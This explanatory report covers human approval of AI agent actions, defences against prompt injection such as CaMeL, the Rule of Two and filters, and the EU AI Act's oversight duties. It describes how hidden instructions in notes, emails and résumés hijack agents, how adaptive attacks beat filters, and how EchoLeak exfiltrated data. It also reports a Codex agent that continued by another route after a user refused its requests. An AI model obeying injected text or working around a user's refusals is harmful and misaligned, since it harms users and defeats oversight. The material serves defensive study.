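After adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules group also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant finish nearly all the required work. Rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time in such a short session.

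Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision until the assistant is waiting for an answer, although it seems like the cautious middle option. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". "Never" would have blocked two cases of overreach without stopping any required action, but participants could not have known that when they chose.

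When the assistant asked for approval, people usually gave it. The group with rules faced 245 cases of overreach, seven per person. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The assistant asked about the other 199, and participants approved 133 of them.

#### Did writing rules make people more lenient?

In an unplanned exploratory analysis, Yan compared how often each group approved overreach when a prompt appeared. The rates were 40.3% for people who were asked to approve every action, 46.1% for those with automatic review and 66.8% for those who wrote rules. This could mean that writing rules makes people careless, perhaps because they feel they have already taken precautions.

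The figures can't show that, because the groups answered different sets of prompts. The first two groups answered prompts about all seven cases of overreach, but people with rules got a prompt only where they had chosen "ask". A cautious participant who chose "never" for private information refused both requests to read it, but the 66.8% doesn't include those refusals.

If all 245 cases are included, 60.4% of the overreach went ahead in the group with rules, and the gap between this group and the people who approved every action shrinks from about 26 points to 20. This smaller gap is the main result. It compares whole designs, which also differed in the number and timing of prompts, and it doesn't show why people said yes. Of the 35 people with rules, 19 joined after random assignment had ended, when Yan was recruiting only for that group. Among those assigned at random, the gap was larger,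 at 25 points.

#### Was it wrong to say yes?

Approving overreach was not always a mistake. In all three groups, more than 80% of the people who got a prompt about calling the airport let the assistant do it, and some may have been glad of the help. Yan counted the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, whether or not anyone minded. But participants had also answered questions about similar actions before the day began. In the group with rules, 56 prompts were for actions the participant had earlier said the assistant should never take, and participants approved 24 of them.

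In the automatic review, a second model referred every case of overreach to the participants. They approved almost half of these cases, even though they knew that the model would refer uncertain actions to them. The effectiveness of this kind of review therefore depends on the user's answers.

All three groups felt about equally in control, much like the recruiters who felt in charge of software they hardly checked. The study was a short simulation in which nobody could lose money or messages, so its results may not predict what people do with their own bank accounts. The rules could also work less well in real use, because Yan had sorted the simulation's actions into categories by hand. When Yan tested software that sorts an agent's tools automatically, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

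### The same facts, arranged differently

Yan's participants got an honest description of each action, which was enough to show what was wrong. A harmful action can also look normal when the user can't see the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but the user has forbidden sending the raw invoices.

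In a study published in November 2026, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them harmful, which gave 960 decisions. Each person used one of four interfaces:

- a conventional prompt with a short description of the action
- a detailed prompt that added the exact file, recipient and other settings
- a log that added the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done, in order of time
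- a summary that contained the same facts as the log but connected them

The summary for report.csv stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. It highlighted the two earlier steps that proved this, but did not say whether the action broke the user's instructions.

| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical time per decision |
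|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People shown the summary had more facts than people shown the conventional prompt, and also had those facts arranged for them, so comparing these groups would not separate the two effects. People shown the log had every fact in the summary, so any difference between the log and summary groups beyond chance must come from the arrangement. That difference could come from any part of the arrangement, such as the summary sentence or the highlighting.

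Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all, and the added benefit of arranging them in a summary is less certain. People with the summary approved 29 of 120 harmful requests, while people with the log approved 39 of 120. After adjustment, the estimated effect of the summary was 7.9 percentage points fewer approvals, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more, which includes no effect. For legitimate requests, the estimate was 1.7 points fewer approvals, with an interval from 10.9 fewer to 7.5 more.

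The intervals are wide because only 20 people used each interface. Each person made six of the 120 decisions about harmful requests in each row, and someone who is careless once is likely to be careless again. The researchers did not preregister their analysis, and they recruited volunteers through social media. The summary did not help with violations that depended on several steps in sequence. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface.

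Real users would see far fewer harmful requests. If one request in a hundred were harmful and people behaved as they did with the summary, they would refuse about 18 legitimate requests for every harmful one they stopped. They would probably not keep refusing that many for long. A hundred decisions at 33 seconds each would also take 55 minutes.

A summary creates its own risk of automation bias. The volunteers' summaries were correct, but in a product, software would have to trace where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues tested such software on 120 harmful requests, and it correctly flagged 107. For some of the other 13, a user could read a confident summary that left out the problem. The researchers say the next study should give people wrong summaries and measure whether they notice.

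### Trust, habit or a deadline

A developer who has approved the same kind of request fifty times might trust the agent, or might have stopped reading the requests. This is a problem for some proposed systems, which learn from past approvals and then decide for the user.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software workers who use AI agents, then surveyed 115 others. They found support for all three explanations. Some people had grown to trust agents that had worked well, and 57% of those who answered the questions about permission said they were more likely to grant it to a tool or vendor they trusted. A third said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar ones. Another described having three hours to deliver something and deciding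 to read nothing.

The same click can therefore mean "I trust this", "I didn't look" or "I have no time". Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. As a compromise, Yan suggests that the software detect patterns, such as repeated messages to one person, and propose a narrow rule for the user to confirm. That is safer than learning silently, but a tired user may also approve the rule without reading it.

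People probably read approval requests less carefully than they think. In the survey, 48% said they read requests carefully and 21% said they approved by default. The survey could not compare these answers with what people did, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The respondents came largely from professional contacts and online communities, so they may have stronger views on the subject than most users.

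Their answers are more useful for finding out what makes people check a request carefully. About three quarters said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all were more comfortable with requests that only read something. Being less wary of reading works well against accidental damage but badly against data theft. EchoLeak, for example, needed only Copilot's permission to read. Most respondents would refuse an agent access to sensitive data, but that is hard to do with a mailbox, where a doctor's letter may sit among newsletters.

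### What a person can judge

People refused 14% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, 45% of the harmful requests with Hossain's conventional prompt, and 60% of the overreaching requests when Yan's participants decided case by case. These figures aren't directly comparable because the people and tasks were different, but the wording of requests and the rarity of dangerous ones probably both matter. The lowest rate came from technical commands with one dangerous request per session, and the highest from plain descriptions of everyday actions, where seven in 18 requests were overreaching.

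The translator is the best judge of what she wants. She can say whether a contract should go to this client, whether a lounge pass is worth $25, or whether she still needs an old file. But she can't tell what a script will do from the command, or where a file's contents came from by its name. Software has to work that out and tell her in plain words who will receive what, where it came from and what limits she set at the start. Salerno and colleagues would add whether she can undo the action, since their interviewees worried much less about a deletion they could reverse.

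If the translator can undo an action, the software may not need to ask her first. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The file system still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because a leak can't be undone. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. That would suit the translator only if she is watching the screen.

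If the agent asked for approval only for payments, messages to new people and access to private files, the user would have fewer decisions to make and more time for each. The agent also has to obey her refusals. One of Salerno's interviewees refused several requests from Codex while fixing a fault, after which it stopped asking and carried on in another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected those refusals. An agent that may not open a password file can still look for the same password elsewhere. To prevent this, the user must be able to forbid the goal as well as the command, and the software must be able to enforce that ban without asking her again.

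## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Approval prompts leave the final decision to a person who may be unable to judge the action. Some designers instead assume that a hidden instruction will eventually fool the model, and build the surrounding software so that it can then do little harm. These designs make an agent less useful, so they are worth having only if less restrictive defences fail.

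### Why filters are not enough

Simpler defences are meant to stop the model from following hidden instructions. A developer can repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, train the model on known attacks, or add a filter that flags suspicious wording. Researchers often test these defences on a fixed list of old attacks, but a real attacker can write a new email when one fails.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Some of the defences were meant to stop hidden instructions, and others to stop users from getting harmful answers from a model. The attacks came from programs that proposed an attack, measured how well it did and revised it, and from a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive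 attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, when the defence was to repeat the user's request, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded over 95% of the time.

These attackers had large computing budgets, and those attacking a filter could see its confidence score, which a stranger emailing the translator could not see. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) limited its attacking program to six rounds of revision, and the only feedback was how often each attack had worked. PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every fixed attack, let through 28% on an agent running GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on one running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues' better-informed attack had reached 71%. PIGuard also removed harmless text that agents needed, which cut the number of tasks they completed by a quarter to a half. Filters are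 still useful against careless attackers, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, but a patient attacker can get past them.

### Three ingredients of a theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. A data thief needs all three: something to steal, a way to give the agent instructions and a way to get the data out. The translator's email agent has all three as soon as she connects it to her mailbox, which holds private letters and can receive mail from anyone and send mail to anyone.

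Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent that works unsupervised may have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

The last property is broader than Willison's. An agent that can delete mail but not send it can still do damage, even though it cannot leak anything. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person who approves the agent's actions.

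Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email bot. The table adds what each version would cost the translator.

| What the designer restricts | How the email agent works | What the translator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads mail only from senders she trusts | Help with enquiries from new clients |
| Private data | It runs in a test mailbox with nothing sensitive in it | Almost everything she wanted it for |
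| Outside action | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after she has checked the draft | Replies to strangers while she is at lunch |

None of these versions is completely secure. A trusted client may forward a stranger's message, and a translator who checks sixty drafts a day may stop reading them. A designer can also overlook one of the properties. Copilot, for example, may have seemed unable to communicate with outsiders until EchoLeak got data out through an image.

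An agent can sometimes switch between versions during a task. In Meta's example, an agent searches the web, then loses its outside connection before it opens private systems. It may have picked up hidden instructions on the web, but it can no longer send out the private data it reads.

### Least privilege

Meta's rule applies an old security principle called *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports guidance from security specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a training organisation. They recommend that software outside the model check every use of a tool against fixed rules and refuse whatever the rules do not allow. They also advise never letting an agent retrieve a record its user could not open. This second limit would protect colleagues'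 files, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak, which stole only material the employee had permission to see.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three mandatory limits for coding agents: they may not connect to arbitrary websites, write files outside their project folder or change configuration files anywhere. The ban on configuration changes should have blocked the step of the Downloads attack in which Codex altered its own settings.

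These limits are coarse. Restricting the translator's agent to existing clients prevents it from answering new ones, but letting it write to anyone means a stranger can get it to write to him. The software can distinguish an address the translator intended from one that somebody planted only if it tracks where each address came from.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, keeps a record of this. It has four parts:

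- **The planner** is a language model that sees the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. It never reads the emails, files or web pages involved.
- **The reader** is a language model that extracts facts from untrusted text. It has no tools.
- **The interpreter** is ordinary software that runs the program one step at a time. It labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
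- **The policies** are fixed rules, written as code. Before a tool runs, the interpreter uses them to check the tool's inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the action.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, discusses an example from the paper. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at their last meeting, and explains that the meeting notes contain his email address and the document's name. The planner might write this program:

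```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(address, document)
```

Suppose Bob, who is in the user's contacts, wanted a draft contract, and the policy allows email only to contacts unless the user approves. The table shows how the request is handled when the notes have not been tampered with and when an attacker has hidden instructions in them to give a different address.

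| Step | Honest notes | Malicious notes |
|---|---|---|
| The planner writes the program | Five steps, based on the request alone | The same five steps |
| The reader looks for the title | "Draft contract" | "Draft contract" |
| The reader looks for the address | Bob's address | The attacker's address |
| The interpreter labels the address | Source: meeting notes | Source: meeting notes |
| The interpreter applies the policy | Bob is a contact, so the email goes out | The address is unknown, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the user |

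If the notes contained an order to forward the whole mailbox, it would have no effect, because the program has no such step and the reader has no tools. The reader's output must also be in the form of an email address, so the reader cannot pass on a sentence of instructions.

In 2023, Willison proposed separating the planner from the reader. This separation alone does not stop the theft in the table, because the attacker can change the address the plan uses without changing the plan itself. Debenedetti and colleagues added the labels and policies to prevent this.

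The labels alone also can't distinguish the legitimate address from the attacker's, because both came from the notes. A policy that refused every address from a file would block the legitimate email too. The interpreter can tell the addresses apart only because the user has a list of contacts. If Bob were not on it, she would have to approve his email herself.

An attacker could also keep Bob's address but replace the document's title with "Salaries 2026". A check on the recipient would not catch this, because Bob is a known contact. A policy can still block this if the salary file's label does not list Bob among its readers, but if the label does list him, he gets the wrong file.

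This design comes closer to meeting Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition than an ordinary agent does. The user's request alone determines which steps the plan contains, and untrusted text can affect only the values those steps use. The design also improves privacy because the company that runs the planner never sees the user's mail. Willison points out that the model that reads the mail could be a smaller one on the user's own computer.

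### The cost in unfinished tasks

Researchers often test such designs on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests. In mid-2025, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller) quoted a 67% completion rate for CaMeL. Other groups have since run CaMeL themselves and got much lower figures. The table gives results from *SecureClaw* (2026), *AgentSys* (2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), the last of which used only the benchmark's banking tasks.

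| Rerun | Attacks that beat CaMeL | Ordinary tasks CaMeL completed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | The paper's own design completed 59 of 97 (61%) |
| *AgentSys* | 0% | 30% | An undefended agent completed more than twice as many |
| Garby and colleagues | None | 18 of 48 attempts (37.5%) | CaMeL without its policies completed about twice as many |

Ma and colleagues likewise found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. All four groups have developed rival designs, so they had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. Some also used weak models such as GPT-4o-mini, which may struggle to write a correct program. But the groups agree that CaMeL stops the benchmark's attacks and leaves many ordinary tasks unfinished. It is uncertain how many it would leave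 unfinished with the best models of late 2026.

Garby and colleagues paired 16 banking tasks with nine attacks each, which gave 144 combinations. In 97 of them, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so separating the planner from the reader was generally enough to stop it. The other 47 require policies, but turning these on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. For example, when a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the amount and payee come from that file, so a policy that refuses payees named in files also blocks the payment the user wants. A commercial product could ask the user to approve the payment, which would let it finish more tasks but require more prompts.

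CaMeL is least suited to open-ended requests. If the translator tells her agent to do whatever an agency asked in its last email, the planner has to write a program without knowing what the agency asked. One of Garby and colleagues' tests asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planner wrote a loop that could run whichever tool the file named. With the policies off, this let the attacker control the agent again, and two attacks succeeded.

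Ordinary agents are most vulnerable when the user's request leaves the choice of action to outside content. When Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini without a defence, fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on such requests, compared with 43.3% on requests that spelled everything out.

Better models weaken the case for accepting CaMeL's lower task completion. The same fixed attacks worked on an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so someone using such a model might reasonably prefer to leave out CaMeL and have the agent finish twice as many tasks. But that rate could rise with a new kind of attack, whereas CaMeL does not have to recognise an attack to stop it. The lost tasks are easier to justify for an agent that pays invoices than for one that sorts newsletters.

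### What fixed policies cannot catch

CaMeL controls what an agent does, but an attacker can still influence what it tells the user. Suppose the translator asks which clients are waiting for a reply, and a hostile email makes the reader leave one out. The agent takes no forbidden action, so the interpreter blocks nothing and the translator gets an incomplete list. Tallam and Miller add that a summary may repeat an instruction hidden in the original document, and the user may then carry it out herself.

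If a manager decides whom to hire from a summary of interviews, a false summary can cause harm by itself. Yet Meta's rule does not cover what Meta considers the less serious results of prompt injection, including false information, and NVIDIA leaves users to deal with manipulated output.

A biased ranking gets through in the same way. If the reader favours résumés in its own style or products with a bestseller claim, it still returns a valid list. A policy can check that every name on the list belongs to a real applicant, but not that the order is fair.

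Some harmful actions match what the user asked for. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose plans can explicitly mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Software that only tracks where data came from can stop this by refusing all payments specified in files, including legitimate ones. Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded this kind of case from the attacks CaMeL was designed to stop.

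Policies can be wrong too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL assumes an honest request and correct policies, and that individually harmless steps can be harmful in combination. For example, one policy might let the agent save any file to a shared folder, and another might let it give clients access to that folder. A company with hundreds of tools would need policies for all of them, and Tallam and Miller expect such policies to be inconsistent and hard to audit.

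Even a correct policy depends on correct labels, and Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL's labelling. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich", changes it to "poor" if the user's bank balance is low, and then emails an outsider if the variable is still "rich". CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the step that changes it runs. When the balance is high, that step doesn't run, so the variable stays public and the outsider can infer from the email that the user has money. This would be hard to exploit because an outsider does not write the program. Garby and colleagues offer an alternative, with computer-checked proofs that it prevents this kind of leak.

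CaMeL also checks one action at a time, so its policies cannot easily express a requirement about a whole task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team whose agent must resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. Their extension turns the planner's program into a map of all the paths it could take, then searches for one that breaks a rule such as:

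Always(computer isolated ⇒ isolation approved)

If the search finds such a path, the planner gets a description of it and tries to repair the program before any tool runs. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

### Few products use these designs

SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, the August 2026 article by a Sophos employee, reports that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or Willison's two-model design. The article was sponsored and Sophos sells security products, but developers of a mainstream agent that used either design would have had good reason to advertise it.

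Simpler limits are more common, though users often have to switch them on. According to Sophos, the AI agent OpenClaw can run its tools in a container that restricts which files they can reach, but only if the user chooses this. Claude Code's automatic check uses part of CaMeL's idea by keeping untrusted text away from the model that reviews actions, but the agent itself still reads that text and plans from it.

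### Who sets the limits

The translator judges each message as it comes up when she uses approval prompts, but with CaMeL somebody has to decide in advance which addresses to trust, who may read each file and which actions always need her consent. Like a commander who sets limits before an attack, that person must understand the system well enough to know what the limits still allow.

Users may not be the right people to write these rules. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who decided case by case. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits that he has trouble thinking through such policies, and hopes for good default settings with a clear interface. But a software company does not know who the translator's clients are. It makes sense for the company to write the rules for each tool and for her to supply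 the facts, such as which clients she trusts and which files must never leave her computer.

The company would also have to tell her what the rules do not cover. If it advertises the agent as safe from prompt injection, she has little reason to doubt a summary that leaves out a client. She would be answerable for an agent whose limits she did not understand, and so would not meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition.

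Her experience would also push her towards looser rules. She notices at once when a policy wrongly blocks an email to a new client, which gives her a reason to relax it, but she may never find out when a policy wrongly lets a message through. To catch those errors, she would need to review the agent's sent messages from time to time, even if nothing seemed wrong.

Tallam and Miller would keep some prompts but match them to the risk. The agent could read non-sensitive data after a basic check, ask for a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and require stronger approval for anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. Prompts could also use CaMeL's labels to show the user where a file or address came from, which the conventional prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study did not do. The translator might read that the agent is about to send her contract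 to an address from the meeting notes that is not among her contacts, but she would still have to decide whether Bob has a new address.

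## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The people who set an AI system's limits need to understand them, and the EU's AI Act makes this a legal duty for some systems. The Act divides the duty between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. With a hiring tool, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is an employer. Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint people who are able to oversee it.

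Both articles apply only to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as certain medical devices. The others serve a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, public benefits and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives opacity as a reason for the law, because it is hard to tell whether an opaque system treated a job applicant or benefits claimant unfairly.

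Email and shopping are not among the eight areas, so Article 14 would not normally cover the translator's agent, even if any stranger could hijack it. It does cover a tool that only ranks job applicants. The Act classifies systems by their purpose, so high autonomy or a large attack surface does not by itself make a system high-risk.

### When the rules start

The rules for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

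The Commission had wanted to tie the rules' start date to the readiness of the supporting measures. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, so the rules will apply even if the technical standards are late.

Older tools may stay exempt for longer. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Act applies to systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The draft gives the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the start date before the postponement. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could keep using an old, biased hiring tool without meeting Articles 14 and 26, although discrimination law would still apply.

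### What the overseer must be able to do

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for one job. Its software scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and shows a recruiter the top five. The table applies the abilities listed in the European Commission's *Article 14* to this example.

| Paragraph | What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when something goes wrong | She knows which kinds of job the provider tested it on, and can compare how often it shortlists men and women |
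| 14(4)(b) | Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to copy such scores, including when the scores are wrong |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether 83 predicts good work or only measures similarity to the job advertisement |
| 14(4)(d) | Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | She can open the other 395 applications and invite someone the tool ranked 200th |
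| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt it before it sends out rejections |

The provider must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". It can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the employer to take, and both kinds must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A tool that rejects people automatically should therefore need stronger safeguards than one that only sorts files.

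The right to override is of little use unless the recruiter looks at some of the 395 applications the tool didn't show her. Reading all 400 for four minutes each would take almost 27 hours, which is the work the company bought the tool to avoid. Reading a random sample of the rejected applications would be more realistic. If 5% of them came from strong candidates, a sample of 20 would give her about a 64% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95^20). Article 14 does not specifically require such sampling, but a provider could recommend it.

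#### When two people must check

Article 14 requires a second person's confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on security cameras to a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

If two people each wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, and their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only one in a hundred. The real figure would probably be higher because both are looking at the same two similar faces. The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

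### Biased data and manipulated résumés

Oversight is meant mainly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its training and test data for possible biases, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. For the recruitment tool, this would include checking whether the past hiring decisions in its training data favoured one group.

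Checking for racial bias usually requires data about race, which EU privacy law restricts. The 2026 amendment lets deployers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards. An employer may therefore run the kind of comparison that exposed Smart Check's bias in Amsterdam, but according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this permission creates no obligation to look for bias.

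Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions and protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. The system must also resist outsiders who try to exploit its weaknesses to change its results, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

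Article 15's list of attacks does not name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in a résumé still seems to fit the general description because it changes the result by exploiting a weakness. An employer's request for a résumé does not invite hidden commands. An applicant who rewrites a résumé with the employer's own model is a harder case, because the model's preference for its own style looks more like an accuracy failure than an attack.

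Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after their release. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group and then learns from its own results, which strengthens the bias. This could happen to the recruitment tool even with a human in the loop. If the recruiter mostly invites the people the tool recommends, and the provider retrains it on her invitations, the tool learns from its own recommendations as if they were her judgement.

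Data can also change without an attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes how a new X-ray machine can alter the images a medical model receives, so that the model no longer works as it did in tests. AI-written résumés could cause the same problem for a hiring model trained on older résumés. A recruiter who sees five names would notice none of these problems, so the provider has to test for them.

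### What the employer must do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to give oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support. A trained recruiter may still be unable to correct a hiring system's mistakes if she lacks the authority to reopen a rejected application, or has so many vacancies to fill that she never has time to.

The employer must also monitor the tool, tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool presents a serious risk even when used according to the instructions, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. This duty could do more good than the recruiter's right to override a score, because stopping a biased tool protects everyone who applies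 later rather than a single applicant.

Keeping logs for six months may not be long enough to find bias. An employer that fills a job twice a year could delete the first log before it has a second shortlist to compare. Companies may also treat appointing an overseer as proof of oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person had the time or information to find a mistake.

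### Adding a human does not lower the risk class

Vendors of hiring software often stress that their customers make the final decision, as Workday has done in court. In draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission says this does not exempt a system from the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which stays the same when a person approves the result. One of its examples, which closely resembles the recruitment tool, is software that ranks a "top 5" for recruiters who can override it. The draft classifies this software as high-risk because its ranking is a main input to their decision. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, draws the same conclusion for employers.

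The Act does exempt some Annex III systems that have no material influence on decisions. To qualify, a system must do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files
- improve the result of work a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
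- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing documents

No exemption applies if the system *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate them, as a tool that scores applicants does.

Under the draft, software that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt from the high-risk class. It loses the exemption if it chooses the qualifications itself, because it then helps decide who can get the job. Some of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed had AI turn a conversation with a manager into a job description and a scoring guide, so their use of AI may have been closer to the high-risk class than they thought.

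General-purpose chatbots can also count as high-risk. If a provider markets a system as suitable for almost anything and does not clearly rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission's draft treats those uses as part of the system's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool may take on the provider's duties.

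#### Agents, guidance and standards

The draft treats an agent made of several connected parts as one system if the parts together serve a high-risk purpose. A company could not avoid the rules by splitting a hiring agent into one module that reads résumés, one that compares them and one that sends invitations. However, the draft covers only whether an agent is high-risk and does not explain how a person should oversee one that takes hundreds of steps. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply with the requirements.

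The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The consultation ran until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. A newsletter, EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines*, gives the end of 2026 as the target for the final version, but the European Commission's page for the draft does not give that date.

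Technical standards are meant to supply the practical detail. A provider that follows an officially recognised harmonised standard can presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, before agents that operate a browser or mailbox were common products. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, noted that the bodies were still working on the standards and had published nothing on how to make overseers aware of automation bias. Until they do, a provider has to decide for itself what counts as effective oversight of an agent, and a regulator may later disagree.

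### Two objections to relying on overseers

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies. The research suggests that people cannot do what these policies expect, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice, reject its good advice and bring in their own biases. Green argues that the promise of oversight therefore makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable. An agency can adopt a controversial system, point to the official who checks its results, and avoid having to show that the system should be in use at all.

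In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies technology and society, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on their panel suggested that it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

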